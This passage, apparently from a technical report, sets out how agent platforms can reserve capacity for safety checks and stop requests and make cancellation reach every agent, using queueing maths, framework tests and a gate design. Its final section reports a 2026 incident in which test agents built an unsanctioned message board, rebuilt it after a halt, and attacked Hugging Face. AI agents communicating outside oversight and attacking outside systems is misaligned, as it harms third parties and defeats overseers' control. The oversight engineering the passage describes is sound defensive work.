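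Protective functions therefore need their own token budget, which agents can't use. The platform can calculate the size of this budget before it accepts a run. If a run may take 40 actions that need checking, and each check uses up to 3,000 tokens, the platform sets aside 120,000 tokens for checks. If it doesn't have enough tokens to do this, it should delay the run. Because the number of actions is limited, so is the number of checks, and an attacker can't use up the budget by triggering them repeatedly. Cancellation and revocation should need no budget. The checks also need free slots at the model service, which a separate budget doesn't guarantee.

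If agents and safety checks share a provider account, reaching the provider's spending cap on that account stops both, even if they use different keys. The checks need a provider account with its own cap, or the platform's budgets have to stop agents well before they reach the provider's cap.

### Hard stops, pauses and reduced service

When a run reaches its limit, the platform can stop it, ask a person whether to continue, or let it finish more cheaply. Only a hard stop limits spending without relying on a person or a model, but it can leave work half done, for example if the agent has sent a refund request but hasn't yet recorded it. The platform can reduce this risk by reserving enough budget to record what the run has completed. A budget stops only new calls, so the platform still has to cancel those already running.

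A run budget set at the 95th percentile of normal use will interrupt one legitimate run in 20, or 50 a day on a platform with 1,000 daily runs. *OTora* describes the opposite danger, that a generous limit leaves room for slow, persistent attacks.

Pausing a run at its limit preserves legitimate work, and *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* favours asking the owner over refusing outright. At two minutes each, 50 decisions take 100 minutes, which is manageable. But a flood can send hundreds of runs to their limits within minutes, and Reid and colleagues warn that reviewers under pressure may start approving requests by reflex. When the number of waiting requests passes a set level, the platform should stop queueing new ones and leave those runs halted. A paused run should also release its worker and model slots.

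When a run has used about 80% of its budget, TokenOps can switch it to a cheaper model, shorten its prompt and instruct it to answer from what it already has. It halts the run only if these measures fail. In Microsoft's 27 trials of the system, the average cost per run fell from 6.8 cents to 1.4 cents, and the number of runs that finished within the cap rose from 18 to 26. These figures show that the system controls cost, but not whether the cheaper runs produced correct answers. A cheaper model may also be easier to mislead, so a platform shouldn't make the switch just before an agent takes an important action, and it should never switch the model that runs safety checks.

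The three responses work best in sequence. The clerk's run might switch to a cheaper model at 80% of its budget, pause at 100%, and stop permanently at 150%, even if someone approves more spending. The extra 50% has to come out of the clerk's daily allowance, and the platform should grant it only once. If each approval added more money, a busy reviewer's approvals could become as automatic as Albergotti's $5 purchases.

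## Reserving capacity for stop requests and safety checks

During a flood, there may be no free model slot for a safety check, even if it has its own budget, and no free worker or connection for a stop request. A platform can put these requests at the front of the queue that agents use, reserve the last few slots of a shared pool for them, give them a separate pool, or build them a path that shares nothing with agent work.

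| Design | Idle cost | What still fails | Who may use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priority in a shared queue | None | Long calls hold every slot; both kinds of work need the same lock or database | Requests that the gateway itself labels as urgent |
| Reserved slots in a shared pool | The reserved slots, most of the time | Urgent requests outnumber the slots; shared locks and databases | Named operators and services |
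| Separate pool | Every slot the pool isn't using, unless it lends them | Shared databases, processors and provider accounts | One kind of request |
| Separate path | A second set of servers, logins and storage, and their upkeep | The worker receives the order and doesn't act on it | A few operators and automatic stop rules |

Engineers developed these designs for telephone networks, databases and server clusters. The evidence for them comes from those systems rather than from measurements on agent platforms.

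### Priority in a shared queue

On the example platform, with 100 slots and 5-second calls, a slot comes free every 5 ÷ 100 = 0.05 seconds on average, even when the queue is a minute long. A stop request or safety check that goes to the front of the queue therefore waits a fraction of a second instead of a minute. This design sacrifices the least capacity of the four because it holds no slots idle.

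Priority helps much less when there are few workers or their jobs take a long time. Suppose stop requests go through a pool of four workers, each running a ten-minute tool job that it can't interrupt. A worker comes free every 150 seconds on average. But if one agent started all four jobs at the same moment, a stop request that arrives just afterwards waits almost ten minutes, even at the front of the queue.

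A platform can avoid that wait by ending a running agent call to make room, which is called preemption. *A Study of a Loss System with Priorities* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2023) analyses preemption in a system with a fixed number of slots and no queue. The system refuses a top-priority request only if every slot is already serving top-priority work, so lower-priority work does not affect whether the request is accepted.

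This protection wastes some of the agents' work. The example platform makes 4 safety checks a second, and when every slot is busy, each check ends one agent call. If the platform picks the calls at random, each has run for about 2.5 seconds, so the platform throws away 4 × 2.5 = 10 slot-seconds of work every second, a tenth of its capacity. Ending the newest calls wastes much less. Preemption suits model calls because the platform can repeat them, but it is dangerous for a tool call that is halfway through a set of payments.

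### Deciding what to drop first

Any priority scheme needs an order for refusing work. Google's *Handling Overload* describes four priority classes that the company's internal services attach to every request. The last column of the table lists suggested ways an agent platform could use them.

| Class | Meaning at Google | Possible use on an agent platform |
|---|---|---|
| CRITICAL_PLUS | Failure has a serious effect that users see | Stop requests and revocations |
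| CRITICAL | The default for production work, with less severe effects | Safety checks, approvals, audit records |
| SHEDDABLE_PLUS | Batch jobs that can retry minutes or hours later | Runs that a person is waiting for |
| SHEDDABLE | Work that is often partly unavailable | Scheduled runs and optional sub-agents |

When a customer exceeds its quota, a Google service refuses requests in a given priority class only if it is already refusing all requests in lower classes. Google also expects each service to have enough capacity for all its predicted traffic in the top two classes, because prioritizing requests doesn't increase the number a service can handle.

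On an agent platform, this order drops agent calls before safety checks. Dropping an agent call also removes the need for any check that would have followed it, while dropping a check leaves the proposed action waiting for a decision.

At Google, a request passes its class on to any requests it triggers. This is a good rule for sub-agents, which should not become more important than the run that started them, but it is the wrong default for safety checks. A check triggered by a nightly scheduled run would inherit the lowest class and be among the first requests dropped, so the gateway has to raise the class of each check itself. It should also ignore any class an agent requests, since a malicious tool could tell the agent to mark everything as critical.

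Refusing requests also uses resources, and Google warns that a server can become overloaded even when it spends most of its processor time refusing requests. Google's client programs therefore block some of their own requests once they have attempted twice as many as the server accepted over the previous two minutes. They keep a separate count for each class of request. The program that runs an agent could do the same. If it kept only a single count, though, a run of refused agent calls would lead it to block its own safety checks.

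### Locks, databases and requests that wait for each other

Priority determines which request gets the next slot, but many requests also need other resources, such as a database lock. Suppose an agent's tool call has locked the database row that records the run's status, and a stop command has to change that row. The command gets a slot at once but occupies it while waiting for the lock. A few stop commands waiting this way can fill a small reserve without stopping anything. Writing stop commands to a separate table, which agents can read but not lock, avoids this particular problem.

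Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs on a cluster of machines, has the same limitation. Every command to the cluster goes through its API server, which can give some requests priority over others. *KEP-1040* (2019), the design document for this feature, aims to protect only the API server's processor and memory, and explicitly excludes etcd, the database behind the server. An urgent request can therefore get through the API server quickly but still have to wait for etcd.

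A worse failure can occur when one request waits for another that it triggered. Suppose the example platform also has 100 workers, and each worker waits while a safety check examines its agent's next action. If the checks need workers from the same pool, then once all 100 are waiting, no check can start and no worker can continue. Moving the checks to the front of the queue doesn't resolve this deadlock.

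Kubernetes' *API Priority and Fairness* warns of deadlocks in chains of requests like this. One remedy is to put the secondary requests at a higher priority level than the originals, with their own slots. If the originals can come from any level, the secondary requests have to be exempt from the limits. On an agent platform, safety checks therefore need workers that agents can't occupy. If a check calls another service that also uses workers, that service needs workers that checks can't occupy.

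### Reserved slots in a shared pool

Telephone engineers have long kept a few circuits free for preferred calls, a practice called trunk reservation. *Sharing within limits* (2018) explains that a network can reserve the last k circuits of a link for calls on their direct route and refuse rerouted calls when k or fewer circuits are idle. If the example platform reserves 5 of its 100 slots this way, agents can start a call only while more than 5 slots are free, and the reserve takes up at most 5% of capacity.

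Even a small reserve can almost completely separate two kinds of work in a busy pool. *Analysis of a trunk reservation policy in the framework of fog computing* (2016) models two data centres, one of which accepts the other's overflow but keeps some capacity for its own customers. In a numerical example where the centre accepting overflow is heavily loaded, the refusal rates quickly approach those of two fully separate centres as the reserve grows.

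The database PostgreSQL reserves connections for administrators. According to PostgreSQL's *Connections and Authentication*, a server typically allows 100 connections and keeps the last three for superusers, the accounts with full control. The owner can also reserve connections for accounts with a particular role, though the default is zero. If five are reserved this way, ordinary programs can connect until eight connections are left, and accounts with the role until three are left. An agent platform could give that role to its stop service and leave the last three connections to the people who repair the database.

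A reserve works only if few accounts can use it. In *superuser_reserved_connections and max_connections*, a message to a PostgreSQL mailing list, an administrator reports frequent connection-limit errors and says that all their users are superusers. Any program can then take the reserved connections. The same happens if agents and the stop service log in to the database with one shared account.

The reserve also has to be the right size in advance, because PostgreSQL reads both settings only when the server starts. Enlarging it during a flood would require a restart, which disconnects every client and can cause many to reconnect at once.

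### A separate pool

PostgreSQL's developers found that reserved slots didn't suit every important function. A PostgreSQL server can send a continuous stream of changes to standby copies, and each stream needs a connection. Paquier, a PostgreSQL committer, describes a change that gave these connections their own slots outside the shared limit, because connections reserved for superusers were not a correct solution. Haas (2023) confirms in *Update docs and error message for superuser_reserved_connections* that the two pools are separate.

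Safety checks on an agent platform need capacity all the time, as these streams do, whereas stop requests are more like an administrator's emergency login. This is a reason to give checks a separate pool, even if a small reserve is enough for stop requests.

Kubernetes divides its API server's capacity into several pools, called priority levels. One reason for this design, according to the project, was a bug that made one of its controllers, the programs that keep a cluster in its intended state, send requests in a tight loop, much as a runaway agent might. With separate levels, such a loop can use only its own level's capacity and whatever other levels lend it.

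The administrator gives each level a number of shares, and Kubernetes converts them into slots, or "seats", with this formula:

seats for a level = total seats × the level's shares ÷ all shares, rounded up

Suppose an agent platform divides 100 seats by the same rule, with 10 shares for stop requests, 70 for safety checks and 120 for agent work. The levels get 5, 35 and 60 seats. Someone then adds a fourth level for reporting and leaves its shares at the Kubernetes default of 30. There are now 230 shares, so the safety checks drop from 35 seats to 31 (100 × 70 ÷ 230, rounded up), although nobody changed their setting.

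Each level can lend unused seats, up to a percentage that is zero by default. If the safety checks can lend 40% of their 35 seats, agents can borrow up to 14, and the checks always keep at least 21. Lending leaves fewer seats idle, but the server takes back lent seats only at its periodic adjustments. On an agent platform, a lent slot would also stay busy until the agent's call ended. If a flood began while slots were on loan, the checks would therefore be short of capacity. A short adjustment period and a low lending limit reduce this risk.

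The API server also has an exempt level, whose requests start immediately and don't count towards any limit. By default, this level admits a group of top administrators, so that misconfigured limits can't lock everyone out. It suits stop requests, provided the platform can verify the sender with little computation. Safety checks still need limits, because agents trigger them and could otherwise create unlimited load.

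The Kubernetes documentation describes a similar choice for health checks, which are requests that test whether a server is working. By default, certain health checks arrive without credentials and share a priority level with other traffic, which can crowd them out. The administrator can exempt them from rate limits, but then anyone who can reach the server can send an unlimited number of health checks. The documentation suggests using a filter to block health checks from outside the cluster.

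Some long-running requests, including remote commands, bypass these levels. An engineer who copies the design should look for agent work that also bypasses the levels, such as a tool that keeps a connection open for an hour.

### A path that shares nothing with agent work

Linux and similar systems can limit how many processes, or running programs, a user has. A faulty program that keeps starting copies of itself soon reaches that limit. Most typed commands start a new process, so the user then can't run a separate program to end the copies. The Bash shell, which reads what the user types, has a built-in command for ending processes, called *kill*. Because the shell is already running, *kill* doesn't need a new process. Its help text gives this as one of two reasons for building it into the shell.

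An agent platform can apply the same principle by setting up everything a stop order needs in advance. Each worker keeps a small listener running on a separate connection. The service that sends stop orders has its own address, storage and local list of the people who may use it. It doesn't need the dashboard, the main login service or the agents' database.

The built-in command helps only a user who already has a shell open, since logging in would require a new process. Cloudflare's customers had a similar problem in November 2025, when those already logged in could still reach the dashboard but most others couldn't. Operators on duty therefore need either an open session or an emergency credential that the separate path can verify by itself. Such a credential is a target for theft, so it should only allow its holder to stop runs.

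This design costs the most, because the platform needs a second set of servers and someone to maintain them. A path that nobody uses can also break without anyone noticing, as Oswal and Cadeddu found with the component that verified nothing for fifty days. Sending some routine stop requests through the separate path would reveal a fault sooner. Even when a stop request arrives, the agent's worker may keep running, just as a program may ignore the signal that *kill* sends by default.

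### What a model provider's quota guarantees

Many platforms rent their model capacity from a provider, so their slots are the provider's limit on calls or tokens. The gateway can hold back part of that limit for safety checks, but only if it counts every call on the account. A script that uses the same account directly will consume the reserve without the gateway detecting it.

A provider may offer separate limits for each project, a priority tier or dedicated capacity. Separate limits are the easiest to misunderstand, because they set a maximum and may not guarantee any capacity. Google gives the example of a service with 10,000 processors whose four largest customers have limits of 4,000, 4,000, 3,000 and 2,000, a total of 13,000. The owner relies on the customers not all reaching their limits at once. If a provider does the same, a project with a limit of 300 safety checks a minute can't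 run more than 300, and isn't guaranteed capacity for that many.

A priority tier may move safety checks ahead of other customers' calls, but not ahead of calls from the platform's own agents if they use the same tier. Dedicated capacity gives checks a separate pool, provided that agents can't use it. A small checking model on the platform's own machines also provides separate capacity, and it keeps checks working when the provider fails. The engineer should ask the provider whether an organisation-wide limit applies on top of the project limits, and what happens to priority calls when the provider is at capacity.

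### How many slots to reserve

Telephone engineers have used a formula called Erlang B for about a century to decide how many lines to install. It gives the share of requests that find every slot busy. Its main input is the offered load, which is the average number of slots that the requests would occupy if there were always enough:

offered load = requests per second × average seconds per request

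One safety check a second that takes 2 seconds gives an offered load of 1 × 2 = 2. Two slots are far too few for it, because checks arrive irregularly. Sometimes four arrive within 2 seconds, and sometimes none do. For an offered load A and k slots, the formula is

share refused = (A^k ÷ k!) ÷ (1 + A + A² ÷ 2! + … + A^k ÷ k!)

where k! means 1 × 2 × … × k. With A = 2 and k = 5, the top is 32 ÷ 120 = 0.267, and the bottom is 1 + 2 + 2 + 1.333 + 0.667 + 0.267 = 7.267. The result is 0.037, so five slots refuse 3.7% of checks.

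| Slots for checks | Refused at one check a second (load 2) | Refused at five checks a second (load 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 21% | 73% |
| 5 | 3.7% | 56% |
| 8 | 0.09% | 34% |
| 15 | Practically none | 3.6% |
| 21 | Practically none | 0.09% |

With eight slots, a platform refuses fewer than one check in a thousand on a normal day, but about a third of them if a flood multiplies the checks by five. Keeping refusals at 0.09% during that flood requires 21 slots, and an average of 19 would be idle when there is no flood.

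Larger pools need proportionally less spare capacity. The example platform makes 4 checks a second, each lasting 5 seconds, for an offered load of 20. With the 35 slots from the worked split, it refuses 0.07% of checks. If it loses four slots to the reporting level, it refuses 0.5%. While 14 slots are on loan to agents, it has 21 left and refuses 13%.

The formula assumes that requests arrive independently at a steady average rate, that each takes one slot, and that refused requests don't return. It makes no assumption about how request durations vary. Yang and colleagues confirm that for top-priority work only the average duration matters, even with preemption.

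A flood can violate all of the assumptions about arrivals. If a model makes ten tool calls in one reply, ten checks arrive together, and eight slots must refuse at least two. Programs that retry refused checks add to the load. Checks may also take longer because agents are using the same processors. If the average duration rises from 2 seconds to 4, the load doubles, and eight slots refuse 3% of checks instead of 0.09%, even if the arrival rate stays the same. The formula therefore gives a minimum, and the engineer should enter the duration measured on a busy platform.

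In another respect, Erlang B is too pessimistic, since most platforms let a check wait briefly instead of refusing it at once. Erlang C, a related formula in *Introduction to Queueing Theory and Stochastic Teletraffic Models* (2013), covers queues. With five slots and an offered load of 2, about 6% of checks have to wait, and those wait two-thirds of a second on average. If checks can wait that long, five slots may be enough on a normal day.

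A queue doesn't help for long once checks arrive faster than the slots can complete them. If each check takes 2 seconds, eight slots can complete 8 ÷ 2 = 4 checks a second. If five arrive every second, the earlier formula for a growing queue gives a wait of 8 seconds after 32 seconds of flooding. With the 2 seconds needed to run each check, checks then begin to miss a ten-second deadline.

Stop requests are much easier to provide for. Suppose operators and automatic rules send six a minute, and each takes half a second to process. The offered load is 0.05, and with two reserved slots the platform refuses about one request in 840. If a flood makes people send ten times as many, the load is still only 0.5, and with five slots the platform refuses about one in 6,300. People can press a stop button only a limited number of times a minute, so a fixed reserve works well as long as agents can't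 send stop requests themselves.

### Admitting actions only as fast as they can be checked

Any fixed reserve of capacity for safety checks can run out, because the agents' activity determines how many checks are needed. The accounting agent that ran up a $50,000 bill made more than four calls a second. If each call had needed a 2-second check, keeping up with that agent alone would have required running more than eight checks at once, on average.

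Separate pools partly protect the safety checks by limiting how many calls agents can make. In the worked split, agents have 60 slots and can make at most 60 ÷ 5 = 12 calls a second. Ordinary work on the example platform needs four checks for every ten agent calls. At that ratio, a flood can produce at most 4.8 checks a second, and with 35 slots for checks, less than 1% are refused. But a malicious tool can raise the ratio by leading a model to ask for ten actions in one reply, and shorter model calls let agents propose actions more often.

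A more reliable method is to link the two rates directly. When an agent proposes an action that needs a check, the gateway queues the check and gives that agent no further model calls until the check is complete, so the agent slows down when checks do. The gateway also limits the length of the queue. With a capacity of 4 checks a second and a maximum wait of 8 seconds, the queue can hold 4 × 8 = 32 checks. Once the queue is full, the gateway holds back further proposals, and the deadline for each starts only when its check joins the queue.

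These steps limit each agent, but new runs could still add agents without end. Admission control therefore has to limit the number of active runs as well:

most active runs = checks completed per second × seconds between one run's checked actions

If each run proposes an action every 20 seconds, eight slots that together handle four checks a second can support 4 × 20 = 80 runs. That leaves no margin for irregular arrivals, so the platform might plan for three checks a second and admit 60 runs. By the Erlang C formula, about a third of checks would then wait, and those would wait one second on average. The platform should measure the interval between actions instead of assuming it, and admit fewer runs when the interval shortens. Runs that use sub-agents propose actions more often, so each should take up more of the limit.

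In the fivefold flood, a third of proposed actions fail their check with eight slots and immediate refusals. If the rates are linked, agents that would have proposed five actions a second slow to four or fewer, and each action is still checked. Actions whose check starts but never returns a result need a separate rule.

One run can still take more than its share of the checks and slow down the others. Kubernetes handles a similar problem by spreading requests over many queues within each level and serving the queues in turn. By default, each source of requests is assigned eight of 64 queues, and a new request joins one of the shortest of the eight. A quiet source is badly affected only if busy sources fill all eight of its queues. The chance of that is less than one in a billion with one busy source, about one in 2,000 with four, and 36% with 16.

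An agent platform that copies this method has to decide what counts as a source. If every agent counts separately, a run with 73 agents counts as 73 busy sources, and the protection fails. If the whole run counts as one source, its agents share eight queues. A user could still get around this by starting many runs, so the platform also needs a limit for each user.

The platform can also admit more runs if fewer checks need a model. A fixed rule can allow the clerk's agent to read the payment ledger, which leaves the checking model free to examine the refund request. If fixed rules can decide three-quarters of the actions, the same eight slots support four times as many runs. But the rules have to be strict, because a harmful action that a rule approves never reaches the model.

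## Making cancellation reach every agent and pending action

Reserved capacity gets a stop request onto the platform quickly, even during a flood, but the agents may still keep working. When the platform passes the request on, a worker may be in the middle of a long tool call, a sub-agent that started a second ago may not receive it, or an agent may have just sent an email. In all three cases, a dashboard is wrong if it shows "stopped" as soon as the platform has sent the request.

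### What a cancel command promises

Neither A2A nor MCP, the two common agent protocols, guarantees that cancelling a task will stop it. *AIRLOCK* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) compared the stop controls of seven protocols and frameworks, using official documentation and released software. In A2A, a server tries to cancel a task, "but success is not guaranteed". In the July 2026 revision of MCP, the receiver of a cancellation may ignore it and "is not obligated to actually stop the work". MCP also only recommends that a server end the work when a stream closes.

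A stronger guarantee of cancellation would be hard to keep, since a server can't recall an email or interrupt a tool that has no safe stopping point. A2A also has no command to cancel all tasks at once, so an operator has to list the tasks on each server and cancel them individually. For a run with 73 agents on five servers, that means five lists and up to 73 cancellations, and the lists omit any agent that starts after the operator requests them.

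Frameworks, the software libraries developers use to build agents, vary more. LangGraph can cancel many runs at once, although a tool call may already have started. In Microsoft's Semantic Kernel, agents keep processing any message they received before the cancellation. CrewAI has no stop command, only limits on time and the number of steps.

### Actions that take effect after the stop

In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested these controls against the standard that no action of a run may take effect after the caller learns that the run has stopped, whether through a cancellation or a timeout. An action takes effect when the tool can no longer take it back, for example when it hands an email over for delivery. No framework formally guarantees that it meets this standard, but Khan argues that the controls' names and documentation lead operators to expect it.

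Each test, or probe, is a very small program with one tool that writes a line to a log when its action would take effect. The cancellation probe starts the tool, cancels the run while the tool is working, and checks whether a line appears after the framework confirms the cancellation. The timeout probe does the same with a deadline. The probes use no language model, so their results involve almost no randomness, and Khan got the same verdicts in at least three separate computing environments.

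The result of cancelling a tool often depends on how the developer wrote it. A synchronous tool occupies a thread (a separate strand of the program) until it finishes, and Python can't safely interrupt the thread from outside. An asynchronous tool gives up control whenever it waits for something, such as a server's reply, and the program can end it then.

| Framework | Cancelled with a tool on its own thread | Cancelled with an asynchronous tool | Timeout |
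|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Action takes effect | No late action | Action takes effect |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Action takes effect | No result | No late action |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Action takes effect | No late action | Action takes effect |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Action takes effect | No late action | No late action; the SDK refuses timeouts on synchronous tools |
| CrewAI | Action takes effect | No result | Caller waits past the deadline and the action takes effect |
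| LangGraph.js | Not applicable | Action takes effect | Action takes effect |

LangGraph and Microsoft's framework had no timeout for a whole run, so Khan set the deadline outside the frameworks with ordinary Python code. LangGraph.js runs in JavaScript, which can't interrupt even an asynchronous tool once it has started. An operator who presses stop can't see these details. The OpenAI SDK rejected a timeout it couldn't enforce, which is good design because the developer finds the problem while writing the program.

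Khan also tested Temporal, a system for running long jobs reliably. A tool that regularly reported back to Temporal received the cancellation and did not perform its action. The same tool without these reports completed its action after the cancellation had reached the caller. Long-running tools on an agent platform should therefore report back regularly, ideally before every email or payment rather than once per call.

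Khan ranks cancellation failures below approval failures because only the action already in progress escapes cancellation. That is less reassuring during a flood, because 64 actions can escape if each of 64 agents has a tool call in progress. A single call that sends 500 emails in a loop may also send all of them. How often this happens is unknown. Khan's search of public issue trackers found 13 direct reports of broken stop controls, only two of which concerned cancellation.

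### Approval leaks in live runs

The paper's largest test with real models measured approvals, so its result can't be used to estimate how often cancellation fails. An agent can ask for several tool calls in one turn. In all five frameworks that can hold an action for approval before it happens, the approval request paused only its own branch. An action on a parallel branch went ahead while the person was still deciding, so rejecting it came too late.

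An action leaked in this way in 215 of 1,200 live runs on LangGraph. Each of the four models had 300 runs, with 133 leaks for GPT-4o, 56 for Llama 3.3 70B, 26 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and none for DeepSeek. The test program placed the approval request and the risky action on parallel branches, so a leak was almost certain whenever a model issued the risky call together with a harmless one, and it happened every time.

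The 18% rate doesn't estimate how often this happens in ordinary use, because Khan chose three tasks that tend to produce such combinations. On τ-bench tasks, which Khan didn't write, the models made 71 sets of calls that included an action needing approval, and none of these sets also included a harmless lookup. GPT-4o sometimes asked for two risky actions at once.

The finding still matters to an operator who responds to a flood by pausing runs until their owners approve more work, because a pause in these frameworks doesn't stop a run's other branches. The platform has to block those branches' actions separately.

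### A gate that refuses late actions

Since a framework may be unable to stop a tool, Khan's remedy is to stop the tool's action instead. A separate program called SoundGate acts as a fence. Before a tool does anything that changes the outside world, a short piece of code around it sends the gate the run's identifier, a key that identifies the action, and whether the action needs approval. The gate then asks four questions in order:

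1. Has someone cancelled this run? If so, it refuses.
2. Has it already released this action? If so, it refuses the duplicate.
3. Has a person rejected this action? If so, it refuses.
4. Does the action need approval? If so, it holds the action until a person decides. Otherwise it releases it.

Cancelling a run marks its identifier and discards any actions the gate is holding for it. A leftover thread can keep computing, but the gate blocks its actions. In Khan's tests, the gate blocked these late actions in all six frameworks, and it still blocked a cancelled run's actions after Khan killed and restarted the gate. On τ-bench, it also released all 20 legitimate changes that an agent submitted.

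Khan tested the gate on one workstation with 128 client programs. It handled about 12,000 admissions a second, saving every decision to disk before replying, and 99% of replies came within about 17 milliseconds. A single client completed only 124 admissions a second because it had to wait for the disk each time, while many clients can share one disk write.

If 50,000 agents each take an action every 20 seconds, they send the gate 2,500 requests a second, about a fifth of what it handled in the test. If they all act at once, the last one waits about four seconds. But Khan's test used a closed load, in which each client waits for a reply before sending its next request, so it doesn't show how the gate behaves when requests keep arriving faster than it can answer them.

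The gate can't recall an action it has already released. Cancelling a run can also leave a multi-step action unfinished. For example, if a tool has reserved money on a customer's card and the operator cancels the run before the tool collects the money, the reservation stays in place until someone removes it.

The fence also works only for tools that check it. If a developer forgets to add this check to a tool, nobody notices the gap until that tool acts after a stop. Khan closes this gap for network traffic by having the operating system block every connection from the tool except the one to the gate. A tool without the check then fails with an error the first time someone uses it. Tools that act through shared files or memory need similar restrictions.

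### The order in which to stop a run

A platform with a fence can stop a run in five steps. The order matters because each step prevents the run from undoing the next.

| Step | What it ends | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Refuse new work | New sub-agents, retries and triggers | Existing agents act and call models |
| 2. Fence actions | Actions that haven't passed the gate | Released actions finish; agents still use slots |
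| 3. Signal running agents | Agent loops that check for the signal | Some tools keep running |
| 4. Abort model calls | Waiting for replies, and perhaps generation | The model service may keep generating |
| 5. Clear queues | Leftover jobs and messages | Released actions may still have unknown results |

The platform should refuse new work before it stops agents, because stopping one agent can cause another to start. A parent agent may replace a failed sub-agent, and a job queue may hand a job to a second worker when the first one disappears. If the platform stops agents while replacements can still start, the number of agents may not fall.

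The fence comes next because it limits harm without any cooperation from the agents. The remaining steps mostly save money and capacity, so delaying them does less damage. The fence has to let audit records through, but it should block clean-up actions by the stopped agents, such as withdrawing a half-finished refund. A new run that somebody has authorised should handle those.

The platform should signal agents to stop before it aborts their model calls. If a call fails without that signal, the agent's program can't tell cancellation from a network fault and will probably retry, perhaps at several layers. The signal also lets the program record what it has finished and release database locks, neither of which requires another model call.

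Clearing queues comes last because running agents would refill them. Emptying a queue of pending actions also prevents less harm than it might seem to. In seven test workflows, Zhan and colleagues found that agents had issued only 1 of 76 preventable harmful actions by the time a late alert fired. A fence would also block the other 75, which would have come from work that hadn't run yet.

Each worker can check a job's run when it takes the job and discard the job if the run has stopped, so the platform doesn't need to search its queues for the stopped run's jobs. If checking and discarding a job takes 10 milliseconds, one worker can clear a backlog of 1,200 such jobs in 12 seconds. Other runs' jobs, stop requests and audit records remain in place.

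Some actions will have been let through just before the cancellation took effect. The platform should list them for the operator and show "stopping" until it has the result of each. If a reply is lost, a person may have to check the receiving system.

### One version number instead of 50,000 messages

The platform could send each agent its own stop message. If it can send 500 a second, reaching 50,000 agents takes 100 seconds, so the average agent runs for another 50 seconds. If each agent takes one action every 20 seconds, they take 50,000 × 50 ÷ 20 = 125,000 more actions after the operator presses stop. Agents that start during those 100 seconds aren't on the list of agents to stop.

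A version number avoids this delay. Suppose the run has version 7. The service that creates agents gives each one a signed token with the run's identifier and the number 7, and sub-agents inherit both. To stop the run, the platform changes the number to 8 in one place. Every gateway compares the number on an incoming action with the current one and refuses any action marked 7. This blocks actions from agents the operator doesn't know about, including any that inherit the old number after the change.

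A simple "stopped" flag would also work until somebody wanted to resume the run, because clearing the flag would let through delayed actions from the stopped agents. With a version number, the resumed agents carry 8 and the old ones still carry 7, so the system can still reject the old agents' actions. SoundGate has no version numbers. It avoids the problem by never reopening a cancelled run, so resumed work needs a new run identifier.

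The new number must reach the gateways quickly. If they read it from the central store for every action, 50,000 agents cause 2,500 reads a second, and more during a flood. If 20 gateways each keep a copy and refresh it every second, the store handles only 20 reads a second, but up to 2,500 actions can pass before the copies update, one-fiftieth as many as separate messages would allow.

The number can also change between the check and the action, so a gateway may read 7, find that it matches, and release the payment a millisecond too late. Zhan and colleagues prevent this by having the gateway check each action again at the last moment, while holding the same lock that a stop command needs. The stop therefore comes either before the action or after it, and the log records which came first. With 20 such gateways, the platform can confirm the fence once all 20 have replied, instead of waiting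 for 50,000 replies.

The method fails if an agent can reach a tool without going through a gateway, or if the gateway takes the number from the agent without checking the signature. It also fails if a gateway loses contact with the store and keeps accepting its old copy of the number, so the copy needs an expiry time. The store has to save the new number before it confirms the stop. Otherwise, a crash could restore the old number and let the stopped agents act again.

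If the fence checks only tool calls, 50,000 agents can keep calling models and filling slots even if it works perfectly. The model gateway should check the same number, so that each agent stalls at its next model call. The platform still has to signal the agents to stop, or they may flood the gateway with retries of refused calls.

An agent's work can also continue under another identifier. If an agent sends an email that triggers a new run, the new run has its own version number and the fence doesn't cover it. When the platform can recognise the connection between the two runs, it can pass the original run's identifier to the new one. A tool may also have asked an outside service to do something next week. The operator can find such requests in the log of released actions and cancel them by hand.

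### Whether a dropped connection ends a model call

When a platform aborts a model call, it often just closes the connection. This proves that the caller has stopped waiting, but not that the model service has stopped generating text, freed the slot or stopped charging. MCP's rule that a closed stream counts as a cancellation applies to MCP servers, so it doesn't establish what a model provider does when the connection closes. Khan's probes don't establish this either, because they used no model.

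The difference is small for ordinary calls on the example platform, which end within about 5 seconds, but it matters for the long replies that a malicious tool can provoke. A reply of 16,384 tokens at 50 tokens a second takes about five and a half minutes. If 64 agents are each waiting for a reply that long and the service ignores the closed connections, 64 of the platform's 100 slots could stay busy for several minutes after the stop.

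An engineer can test this for each provider and type of call by requesting a very long reply, closing the connection after two seconds, and comparing the recorded usage with that of the same call left to finish. If the usage is about the same, the service kept generating and charging. Low usage shows only that charging stopped, so the engineer also has to check whether the provider freed the capacity. To do that, the engineer fills the platform's limit on simultaneous calls, closes all the connections, and times how long the provider takes to accept a new call.

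Both tests should go through the platform's gateway, since the gateway may keep its connection to the provider open after the agent's connection has closed. They should also cover streamed replies, ordinary replies and any background jobs the provider runs, because these can behave differently. If the provider offers a cancel command, the platform should use it and test it in the same way.

Until the provider reports the final usage, the tokens reserved for the call should stay charged to the run's budget.

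### OpenAI's halt in July 2026

A stop can reach every running agent and still fail because its scope is too narrow. OpenAI encountered this during internal tests of its models' cybersecurity skills. OpenAI says it intends agents to stay isolated from each other in most of its training and testing, but some had set up a message board on an internal service they shared. According to OpenAI's technical report, that service had an outage in early July.

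Monitoring had flagged the activity, but its significance wasn't apparent and the run continued, according to Zhan and colleagues' summary of the published reports. OpenAI later halted the experiments and wiped the service. Within two days, newly started agents had built another message board.

Redwood Research investigated the incident with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Redwood reports that new experiments on 8 July launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the unsanctioned board, and about 700 attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI learned of that breach only a week later, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), so it couldn't have targeted the attack for cancellation while it was happening. Axios' *OpenAI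 saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that, in hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

The new agents built the second board, which shows that ending the current agents and deleting what they stored doesn't remove the conditions that led to their behaviour. The incident isn't evidence that the halt missed old agents. A new version number for the old runs wouldn't have helped, because new experiments would have started with valid numbers.

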